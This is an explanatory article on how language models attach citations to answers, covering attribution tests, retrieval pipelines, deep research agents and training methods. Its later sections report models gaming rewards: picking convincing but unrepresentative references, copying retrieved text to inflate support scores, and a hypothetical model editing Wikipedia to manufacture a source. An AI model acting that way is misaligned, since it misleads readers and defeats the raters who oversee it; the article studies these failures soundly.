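# Language models that cite their sources, and how they can work alongside search engines

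## What it means for an answer to cite its sources

A cited answer is prose that a language model writes in reply to a question, with links, references or quotations attached to its claims. Chatbots that search the web produce such answers, and so does Google in its AI Overviews, the summaries with links on its results page. Deep research agents run many searches, read the pages and write a long report with references. The reader gets a text about web pages instead of the list of pages a search engine would return, and the citations connect the text to those pages.

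### Search engines and language models

A search engine keeps an index, which is a record of the contents of the web pages it has collected. When someone types keywords, the engine matches them against the index and returns a ranked list of pages. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) points out that the ranking strongly shapes which links people click. The user still has to read the pages. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, treat each entry on a results page as a small citation, made up of a title, an address and a short description of someone else's writing.

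A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers its developers adjust during training until it predicts a very large body of text well. Whatever the model can then state without looking anything up is its parametric knowledge. The weights do not work as an index, although Metzler and colleagues have proposed search systems in which a model would replace the index. Huang and Chang explain that training keeps no clear mapping back to particular documents, and that a single sentence of output usually reflects many of them. So a model that supplies a reference from its weights composes it as it does any other text, and the reference may not exist. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test in which ChatGPT answered correctly or partly correctly about half the time, but only 14% of the references it offered were real.

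The answers themselves can be wrong in the same fluent way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues argue that one should expect them on statistical grounds. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than recognising one, which they make precise with a lower bound:

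$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2 \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a model outputs an error just after its first stage of training. The term err_iiv ("is it valid") is how often the same model, used as a classifier, mislabels statements from an even mix of valid ones and random errors. The ratio |V|/|E| compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after this stage. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. This makes err_iiv large, and therefore err as well. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training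 could in principle teach it to abstain, but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models can recall without search tools or supplied documents, and it does penalise wrong guesses. In the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, and declined or only partly answered the rest. So at least one current model mostly abstains when it can't answer correctly. The questions are deliberately hard, and models would score better on everyday ones. Still, the most accurate model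 could not answer about a third of them from its weights, and even when a model is right to abstain, the person who asked is left without an answer.

The usual remedy for hallucination is to have the model look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to a hundred words. One component found the passages closest to a question, and a second, a text-writing model, received the question and those passages. They could update the system by swapping in a newer index, without retraining. Present-day chatbots often use a search engine's index, so many cited answers depend on a search engine. The model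 turns the user's question into several searches and sends them to the engine through a programming interface. Retrieval helps a lot but does not eliminate hallucination. On *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and still in more than 30% with it.

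### When a source supports a claim

Standard retrieval-augmented generation puts documents into the model's input. To give the reader citations, it also needs a mechanism that links parts of the answer to particular documents, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. The papers use several overlapping terms for this link. The broadest is attribution, which means linking a claim in a model's output to a source that supposedly supports it.

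*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition of when a source supports a statement. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies the source along with it and an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

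The running example is a conversation about George Harrison. The user asks how old he was when his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out, and the system replies that he was 25 years old. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but anyone can work it out from those dates, so the statement passes the test. The test applies to a statement that can be understood on its own, so someone first has to use the conversation to expand "he was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

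Human annotators apply the test in two steps. They first read the answer without the source to judge whether it makes sense by itself, because people who can see the source are tempted to fill in gaps. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues want them to fail an answer if its wording misleads, if it drops important context or if it changes even a small detail. Annotators still have to use some judgment. For example, a page that lists the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only for a reader who knows that those three films are the trilogy. Most measurements of citation quality count judgments of this kind, either as citation recall (the share of statements needing support that their citations fully support) or as citation precision (the share of citations that support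 the statement they are attached to).

Support is a relation between a claim and a text, so a supported claim can still be false. If the paragraph about Harrison had misprinted his year of birth as 1942, it would support the false claim that he was 26 and not the true claim that he was 25. Rashkin and colleagues accept this deliberately and leave the reliability of the source to a separate measure.

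Tests of GopherCite showed how widely support and truth can differ in practice. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes this system, built at DeepMind, which answered each question with a claim and a verbatim quotation from a page found through Google Search. The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters who saw each claim with its quotation judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but raters who judged the claims alone, using lists of right and wrong answers, found only 22.2% truthful and informative. The underlying model without quotations was truthful more often (31.0% against 22.4%) but informative less often.

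One of the questions was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters accepted the answer as supported. A strict annotator would object that the page supports only a claim about the slogan, and Menick and colleagues concede that their training data had not covered such cases. The deeper problem, they say, is that the true answer has no source to quote, because hardly anyone publishes a page denying that a drink makes people grow wings. Similarly, one could support "No US President was ever an AI researcher" only by going through the occupations of every president. A system that must quote a source for everything will lean toward claims that someone has written down.

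### Three things that transparency can mean

People often value citations because they make an AI system more transparent. "Transparent" can mean that the reader can check a claim, see what the system read, or learn what caused the answer. A citation can easily provide one of these without the others.

Checking a citation requires only the claim and the source, so it doesn't matter how the system found the source. Huang and Chang describe systems that write the answer first and then search for matching pages. These answers can pass Rashkin and colleagues' test just as other answers can.

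Citations may show only part of what a system read. GopherCite retrieved several pages and generated a batch of candidate answers, each from a single page. A model trained on human preferences then scored the candidates, and the user saw only the top one, which consisted of a claim and a quotation. The user did not see the other candidates or the pages behind them, some of which may have contradicted the answer. A reader who wanted to know what went into the answer would need a record of the searches and all the retrieved pages.

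Learning what caused the answer is harder still, because a model can have a page in its input and still produce the claim from its weights. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the documents it retrieved contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, but knowledge stored in the model's weights very likely supplied a good part of them. Researchers use the term citation faithfulness for whether the model relied on the cited source to produce the claim. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee this, since their training rewarded agreement between answer and quotation regardless of where the answer came from. Li and colleagues describe a separate line of research that tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its training data, which an ordinary web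 citation does not do.

The main purpose of citations is to let readers check an answer. We need the system's search record to show what it read, and experiments on the model to show what caused the answer.

### Why attribution might earn trust, and who interprets the evidence

Being able to check an answer is valuable in itself, and many researchers see it as a route to AI systems that people can reasonably trust. Readers can't tell whether a sentence is true by inspecting the model's weights or by noticing how fluent the sentence is. Menick and colleagues point out that, without evidence, they have to believe the answer or research the question from scratch. A short quotation from a named page makes checking easier, because reading a paragraph takes much less effort than finding it. Li and colleagues add that attribution avoids the very difficult task of having a machine decide what is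 true. The system only has to produce evidence for people to judge. They don't need to trust the model at all, provided that they can open the source, understand it and judge how reliable it is.

Huang and Chang also argue that citations improve accountability. A citation credits the person who did the work and shows readers whose claim they are reading. If a biased statement comes with a reference, readers can see that it comes from a particular author and is not the model's own opinion. Huang and Chang acknowledge that a wrong citation can pass for an authoritative endorsement, which leaves the reader worse off than having no citation. I expect this to matter most where few people check sources, and the argument that citations let readers check claims depends on their willingness to do so.

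An answer can mislead even readers who check every link, because whoever writes the summary also interprets the evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a single study when several other groups have failed to replicate it. The claim passes the test because it holds according to that study, but readers can't learn about the failed replications from the citation. An answer can also present one side of an open dispute as settled, with a sound reference for every sentence. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators would catch a summary that distorts its source, but they compare the answer only with the cited source, so they could miss a misleading choice of source.

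Search engines also select sources, and most users never see a page that ranks fortieth. But someone who opens three results reads three authors in their own words and has to work out how they fit together. In a cited answer, that work is done by the AI layer, the model between the reader and the sources. The operator, the company or body that runs the model, sets how it behaves. The model selects the pages, determines how much weight a dissenting one gets, and keeps or drops qualifications. *Web search in Latin America* found that language models draw on less local and less diverse news than search engines do, and its discussion adds that a synthesised answer makes it harder to see where the sources come from geographically. Someone in Lima or Bogotá could follow every link in such an answer and find every claim supported, but still not learn which local newspapers the system had passed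 over.

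## How a system finds evidence and attaches it to claims

The AI layer selects and interprets evidence in a series of steps that readers mostly don't see, though developers can see some of them. When a program sends a question to Google's Gemini model with Google Search switched on, it receives an answer and a structured record. Google's *GroundingMetadata* explains the record's fields. In Google's example, the question is who won Euro 2024. The model searched for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024", and drew on one page from Al Jazeera and one from UEFA. The record splits the answer into two segments. The first, which states that Spain won, links to the Al Jazeera page, and the second, which begins "This victory marks Spain's", links to both pages.

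### From the question to the links

A system first has to determine whether to search. Google has an optional setting that scores, from 0 to 1, how likely a search is to help. If the score is too low, the model answers from its weights and has no sources to cite.

When a model searches for evidence, the wording of its queries affects what it finds, and a query that already contains an answer tends to return pages that agree with it. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a passage which claimed that California grows more peaches than any other state. Searching for that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

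The search engine then returns candidate pages, and many systems rank them a second time, usually to limit computation. A fast method compares the query with every document in the index, and a slower model reads the query together with each of the top candidates and reorders them. Later steps can't recover the right page if these rankings leave it out.

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured this loss with a small model running on a laptop. The model had to write cited briefs on the research questions of 63 published papers, using a fixed collection that contained every paper in their reference lists. Let G be the papers that the original authors cited, R the papers that the search returned, and C the papers that the brief cited. Then

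$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|} \times \frac{|C \cap G|}{|R \cap G|}$$

The share of the original references that a brief cites equals the share that the search found, multiplied by the share of those that the model used. The search found fewer than half, and the briefs cited about 40%. When Chaganti gave the model the right papers directly, it cited about 60%. The original reference list is only one reasonable selection, so a brief that cites other papers isn't necessarily worse, but the experiment does show that the search missed some references and the model left out others it had been given.

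Next, the system cuts the pages into passages, because whole pages take up too much of the model's input. A cut in the wrong place can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, or a figure from its date. The system must also choose how much of each page to include. In Chaganti's experiment, raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source increased the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%. When the model was given the right papers, the same change increased the share from 37% to 58%. How well the sources supported the claims therefore depended on how much of each source the model was given, and hardly at all on whether it was the right source. The experiment used one small model and an automated judge, and Chaganti mentions an earlier study in which full pages gave worse citations than selected snippets.

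The model then writes the answer with the retrieved passages in its input. Gao and colleagues list earlier studies in which models given retrieved documents added information not found in them, ignored them or contradicted them.

The citation usually starts out as a marker, such as a number in brackets that refers to one of the passages. The model generates markers the same way it generates words, so it can write the wrong number or leave the marker out. It can also put a marker after a sentence that makes two claims when the passage supports only one.

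Finally, ordinary software turns the markers into links. This step can also go wrong. Google gives the start and end of each segment in bytes, and an accented letter takes up more than one byte, so a developer who counts letters will put the links in the wrong place in a French answer. For web pages, the record contains an address, a title and a domain, but not the passage that supports the segment, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence on the page. Older Gemini models also returned a confidence score for each link, but from Gemini 2.5 onwards that field is empty.

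### Writing first and finding evidence afterwards

In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58% of the approaches that use outside sources retrieve them before the model writes. Another 20% work from documents the user supplies, and in 4% the model searches as needed while writing. The remaining 18% write the answer first and then look for evidence.

RARR, which stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision", belongs to this last group. It takes text from any language model, looks for evidence, and edits the text where the evidence disagrees. Gao and colleagues built it by giving PaLM, a Google model of the time, a few worked examples of each step. One of those examples concerns a passage about the nose, which claims that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The procedure runs as follows:

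1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking, for example "How often do your nostrils switch?" It does this three times, and the system keeps all the different questions.
2. For each question, the system fetches five pages through Google Search and slides a window of four sentences across each page. A separate model scores the resulting snippets for relevance, and the system keeps the best one.
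3. PaLM states what the passage implies as an answer to the question and what the snippet implies, and then judges whether they agree. Here the passage implies 45 minutes and the snippet implies about two hours.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and rewrites them, changing as little as possible. The system rejects edits above a size limit. It then takes the revised passage to the next question and snippet.
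5. When it has worked through all the snippets, the system selects up to five to show as evidence. It picks the set A that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S(q_i, e)$$

where S(q, e) is the relevance of snippet e to question q. Each of the N questions thus counts through its best snippet, so there is little to gain from five snippets on the same point.

The corrected passage says that the nostrils switch about every two hours "when you sleep". The snippet gives two hours as an average and doesn't mention sleep, so a strict annotator would still fail the sentence. This is a small flaw in one of the examples from which PaLM was supposed to learn the task.

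An editor could get perfect attribution by throwing the passage away and pasting in the source. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues also measure how much of the original survives:

$$\mathrm{Pres}(x, y) = \mathrm{Pres}_{\mathrm{intent}}(x, y) \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x, y)}{\mathrm{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

The first factor is 1 if human raters find that the revision y fully keeps the intent of the original x, and 0 otherwise. Lev counts the single-character edits that turn x into y. On PaLM's answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35% to 43% and kept the intent of 90% of the passages. An earlier editing system raised the share of supported sentences to 48% but kept the intent of only 16% of the passages, often because it reduced the whole passage to one sentence.

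More than half the sentences still lacked full support after RARR had finished, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. It also makes new mistakes. It replaced the correct original network of a 1980s crime series, NBC, with MeTV after finding a page that advertised reruns on that channel. It also corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand, but left in place the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. PaLM is an old model, and current ones would probably avoid these particular errors. The second error reflects a more general problem, though, because a local edit can break an argument that depends on the edited fact.

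Chaganti also tried several ways to repair the briefs after they were written, such as dropping unsupported claims or moving their citations. The repairs raised the share of supported claims, but the repaired briefs cited fewer of the right papers. None of the repairs did better than the unrepaired draft when both measures were taken into account.

### Citing during writing compared with citing afterwards

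*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that write citations together with the answer with systems that add them to a finished draft. Nearly all of them ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper measured correctness and coverage. Correctness combines how many of the citations match a reference list and how many entries on that list they include. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response.

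The fairest comparison is between the two basic systems with retrieval, since the more elaborate ones differ in many ways besides timing.

| Test set | Correctness, citing during | Correctness, citing after | Coverage, citing during | Coverage, citing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
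| FEVER (checking single claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The difference was largest among the elaborate systems on FEVER, where citing during writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. A plausible explanation is that a second pass can look for a source for every sentence in the draft, and some of those sources will be poor matches. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

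I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers. Saxena and colleagues define coverage almost the same way as the recall used in correctness, yet the two can differ widely (27% and 88% for the same system on FEVER), so it's unclear what coverage adds. They also conclude that retrieval improves citations across all the test sets, but on ALCE the system that cited afterwards scored 88% for correctness without retrieval and 34% with it. The broad trade-off is plausible, but someone would need to repeat the comparison with a stronger model and clearer measures.

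### Quotations and citation functions for developers

Some systems, such as GopherCite, quote their evidence word for word in the answer. Software can check a quotation by searching the source for the same text, which it can't do for a paraphrase. But an exact quotation can mislead if the sentences around it in the source change its meaning.

Some companies build a similar check into their developer interfaces. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a developer sends documents with a question, and the software splits the documents into sentences before passing them to the model. Suppose the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the developer asks about both colours. In the answer, "the grass is green" is linked to characters 0 to 20 of the document, and "the sky is blue" to characters 20 to 36. The model writes a short reference instead of the quoted text, and the software converts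 the reference into the text and its location, so the model can't misquote the document.

Anthropic's citation record is more specific than Google's web record, which marks positions in the answer but not in the source. The two companies are solving different problems, since developers using Anthropic's system already have the documents, while Google's model must find them on the web. Google's record does have a field for the retrieved text when a developer connects Gemini to a private collection.

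Even when a citation gives an exact location, the sentence there may not support the claim, and the model may not have relied on it. Developers also can't count on getting a citation. Anthropic warns that a request for output in a strict data format may produce few citations or none, and tells developers to check that every value has one. Developers can attach a title and background notes to a document, but the model can only read these, not cite them, so a claim that comes from the notes has no citable source. The model also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text.

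### How large a piece of text to cite

A citation can point to a whole document, a passage, a sentence or part of a sentence. In the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, documents (43%) and paragraphs (40%) are the most common, followed by sentences (12%) and individual words or word fragments (2%). Citation of sentences and smaller units is growing faster, though. Anthropic's model can cite one or more sentences, but it can't cite part of a sentence unless the developer splits the document into smaller pieces beforehand.

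A system must also choose how much of the answer each citation covers. When a marker comes at the end of a paragraph, readers have to guess which sentences it supports. Anthropic's example instead cites separate evidence for each half of a sentence.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that citing smaller pieces of source text makes the citations worse, even though it gives the reader less to check. They gave four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, complete documents cut into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and asked 585 questions. Larger chunks contain more evidence, so the researchers compared only statements that cited about the same total number of sentences. For example, they compared a statement that cited four single sentences with one that cited a single chunk of four.

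A language model scored the citations for precision and recall. The combined score was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. For Llama-70B, among statements that cited four to seven sentences, the score rose from 0.51 with single sentences to 0.69 with chunks of four. Across models and amounts of cited text, the median gain over the smallest chunks was 40%, while the correctness of the answers barely changed.

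Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with citing single sentences using a question about a medieval nobleman, Alberic III. The model answers correctly but cites only the sentence with his name, although the family relationship it has to prove is in the sentences that follow. When the smallest unit it can cite is a paragraph, it cites all of these sentences together.

Some of the gain may come from the scoring. Precision counts a chunk as good if it contains anything relevant, which is more likely for a large chunk. Recall doesn't have this problem, because the judge reads all the cited text together. The chunk size can also change how models rank. With chunks of two sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored above the 70- and 120-billion-parameter models, but with chunks of four it scored below them. A reader can still check a paragraph quickly, so citing paragraphs looks like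 a sensible default, perhaps with the most relevant sentence highlighted.

### Where deep research agents lose their sources

A deep research agent repeats these steps many times and divides them among several components, each a language model with its own instructions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline and a searcher retrieves pages as short extracts and summaries. Researchers turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. The orchestrator works mostly from notes about the pages, so a claim can change or lose its source at each handover.

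To find where the mistakes arise, Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence a component writes with the material it received. A model judge first collects everything in that material that supports the sentence. If the supporting text isn't enough, the sentence is a hallucination. The judge then sets aside any supporting text that had no citation. If the rest isn't enough, the component relied on uncited input. A sentence that passes both tests can still lack some or all of the citations it needs.

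To find the source of an error in the final report, the researchers start with the orchestrator and work backwards. If the orchestrator's sentence fails the test, they attribute the error to the orchestrator. If it passes, they test the note it came from, and so on until they find the mistake or reach the original page.

| Component of AI-Q | Share of its sampled output with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports that began there |
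|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from single pages | 3.8% | none |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator makes mistakes less than half as often as the researcher, yet most errors in the final report are traced to it. This is partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report, and partly because the search for an error's source stops at the first faulty component it finds. If the researcher invents something and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore doesn't mean that the researcher's notes were mostly sound.

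About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. In one case, a researcher had correctly cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the researcher's note. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 53% of the errors in final reports. These reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes by codes that readers can't interpret. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator accounted for all final-report errors, and 95% of them were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to pages that don't contain them. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators, which may explain the difference, although Hirsch and colleagues didn't test this by swapping models.

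Errors that pass through several components are harder to notice. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users. A researcher component copied the claim into a note and attached links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator condensed the note accurately. The reader gets a plausible sentence with genuine links, and neither the researcher nor the orchestrator made an error given the input it received.

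These diagnoses come from 20 questions, and the judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of the 50 sentences they checked. That is enough to find a system's weak parts, but the percentages are rough.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations. In the other, they replaced the researchers' notes with the extracts from the pages that the notes cited. Either change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors are three to four points, so part of the gain could be noise. Citation precision rose from 88% to 91% with the added instruction and to 94% with the extracts. The instruction wouldn't have stopped the Space Force claim, which already had citations when it reached the orchestrator. The extracts probably would have, because the invented promise wasn't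 in the articles.

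## How models are trained to cite

A language model can cite without special training. Most of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed rely on prompting, where developers put instructions or worked examples into the model's input. In 45% of the papers, researchers also train the model. They mostly use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good cited answers. Fewer papers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Most of this work deals with citing pages that the model retrieves or is given. Source-aware training, which teaches a model to name the documents behind the knowledge it learned in training, is much rarer.

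WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) established the basic methods. Their scores are now outdated, but the problems their developers described remain.

### Imitation, preferences and selection in WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to research questions on the web. GPT-3 could only read and write text, so the researchers built a text-only browser. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the current part of the web page. It replied with one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link or scroll down. The "quote" command saved an extract as a reference, along with the page's title and domain. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and the saved extracts, and used the extracts to write its answer.

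GPT-3 hadn't been trained to use these commands, so the researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, mostly questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then trained the model to imitate the commands people had issued.

Imitation alone is unlikely to make a model much better than the people it imitates. The researchers therefore also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person saw two answers to the same question, each with its references, and said which was better. They used most of these to train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's preferences. It gives each answer a score r, such that

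$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time.

The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n selection, in which the system researches and answers the question n times and gives the user the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't require training the answering model further, but it takes n times as much computation per question. The alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nakano and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word choices diverge from the imitation model's.

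Selecting the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the reinforcement-learning model. One likely reason is that a system with 64 attempts can visit many more pages and judge them with hindsight. Another is that reinforcement learning may exploit the reward model's mistakes more easily.

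The final system used imitation followed by best-of-64 selection. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, in a test where the researchers had removed the references. These figures measure which answer people liked better overall, not how often the references supported the claims.

### Exact quotations and the option to decline

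Menick and colleagues measured whether the evidence supported the claims, and they required a stricter form of evidence, an exact quotation. Their model, GopherCite, writes a claim, a page title and a quotation as a single string, with fixed punctuation between the parts. While it writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue a passage in the page, so the quotation is always exact. Without this constraint, the fine-tuned model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. The claim comes first, so the model produces its answer before it selects the supporting quotation.

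The researchers had no dataset of answers in this format, so they gave the original model a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of candidates, and kept about 5,000 that human raters judged good. They fine-tuned the model on these and trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons. They then repeated the cycle, using the improved model to produce new answers for rating.

Raters judged whether each answer was supported by its quotation and whether it was a plausible reply to the question. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page containing that claim. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

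On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 80% of answers passed both tests when the reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, compared with 50% when only one answer was generated. The dataset's reference answers, paired with Wikipedia passages selected by human annotators, passed 83.5% of the time. On the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, GopherCite's best version passed 67% of the time. Each set had only about 120 questions, so the margins of error are six or seven percentage points.

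GopherCite also used the reward model to decline questions, replying "I don't know" if the best candidate scored below a threshold. With a threshold that made it decline about 30% of the questions, more than 90% of its remaining answers to the factual questions passed, as did more than 80% of its explanations.

### Why raters wanted references, and what they could not see

References help raters, as they help readers, because checking a claim against a source is easier than researching it from scratch. Nakano and colleagues add that it is also easier to write clear instructions for this kind of check. Raters then agree more often, so the researchers need fewer ratings.

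Human raters see only the evidence that the model has selected. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. GopherCite's reward model has the same limitation because Menick and colleagues deliberately gave it the quotation without the rest of the page, to match what a human rater sees. A quotation that leaves out an important qualification can therefore score as well as a fair one. Training can produce one-sided evidence unintentionally, which is a different problem from an operator's deliberate choices about evidence.

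WebGPT showed early signs of this, usually accepting the assumptions in a question. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such answers were. They expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They also describe an extreme case, in which a model that can fill in web forms edits Wikipedia to create the reference it needs. If a model happened to try this, reinforcement learning would probably reward it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow links, so it had no direct way to do this.

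Both teams suggest debate as a remedy. One model presents evidence for a claim, a second looks for evidence against it, and the rater sees both. If a quotation leaves out a qualification, the second model can quote the missing part. Menick and colleagues add that debate could help with negative claims that no page states directly, because raters could accept such a claim if the second model failed to find a counterexample.

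Neither team tested debate, which works only if the opposing model can find the missing evidence and the rater can weigh the two sides. This brings back some of the work that references were supposed to save. Menick and colleagues also doubt that debate would be enough for claims on which society has not reached a consensus.

### Rewards for citation quality

Newer systems often use a model judge to score answers during reinforcement learning, because human raters can't score them all. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter deep research agent this way. They first fine-tuned it on about 16,000 examples of research, mostly written by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a particular question. The judge scores an answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

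The rubrics change during training. The agent writes several answers to the same question, and another model reads them and the search results behind them, then adds new criteria. Some criteria reward useful information that appears in only one answer. Others penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision. The system drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, because that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. A separate reward encourages citations that support the relevant claims.

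On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, the original model scored 57.2 when given the same search tools. It scored 72.3 after fine-tuning and 88.3 after reinforcement learning. The benchmark measures other qualities besides citation precision and recall, so only part of the gain comes from better citations. Other open research agents don't produce citations and score zero on that part, which makes the comparison with them somewhat lopsided.

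The changing rubrics could also reduce one-sided evidence. The model that writes the criteria is given the results of several searches, so it could add a criterion that penalises an answer for leaving out a result that another answer reported. This doesn't work if none of the searches found the contrary evidence.

Developers also have to choose how much weight to give evidence compared with other goals. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a citation-aware reward only when the agent's final answer is correct. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, overall performance rose as the weight of this reward increased from 0 to 0.3, and fell at higher weights. According to the paper, this is because too much weight shifts training away from finding the right answer.

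Some developers train models with a reward that doesn't measure whether citations support the claims. *O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) instructs its model to cite a source for every key fact, but 60% of the reward in reinforcement learning comes from a judge that grades each report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. The rest depends on how often the model uses its search tools and whether it closes its formatting tags. The team filtered its earlier fine-tuning examples for grounding in evidence, but a report with unsupported citations could still get full marks in the final stage.

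### How models exploit a reward for support

Rewarding support directly creates another problem, which Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied in detail. They used a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. A sentence copied from the passages almost always passes. In one set of answers with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. The reward can be written as

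$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that pass, s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. Suppose that 80% of its own sentences and 95% of the copied ones pass. If the model goes from copying a fifth of its sentences to copying four fifths, R rises from 0.83 to 0.92, although its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

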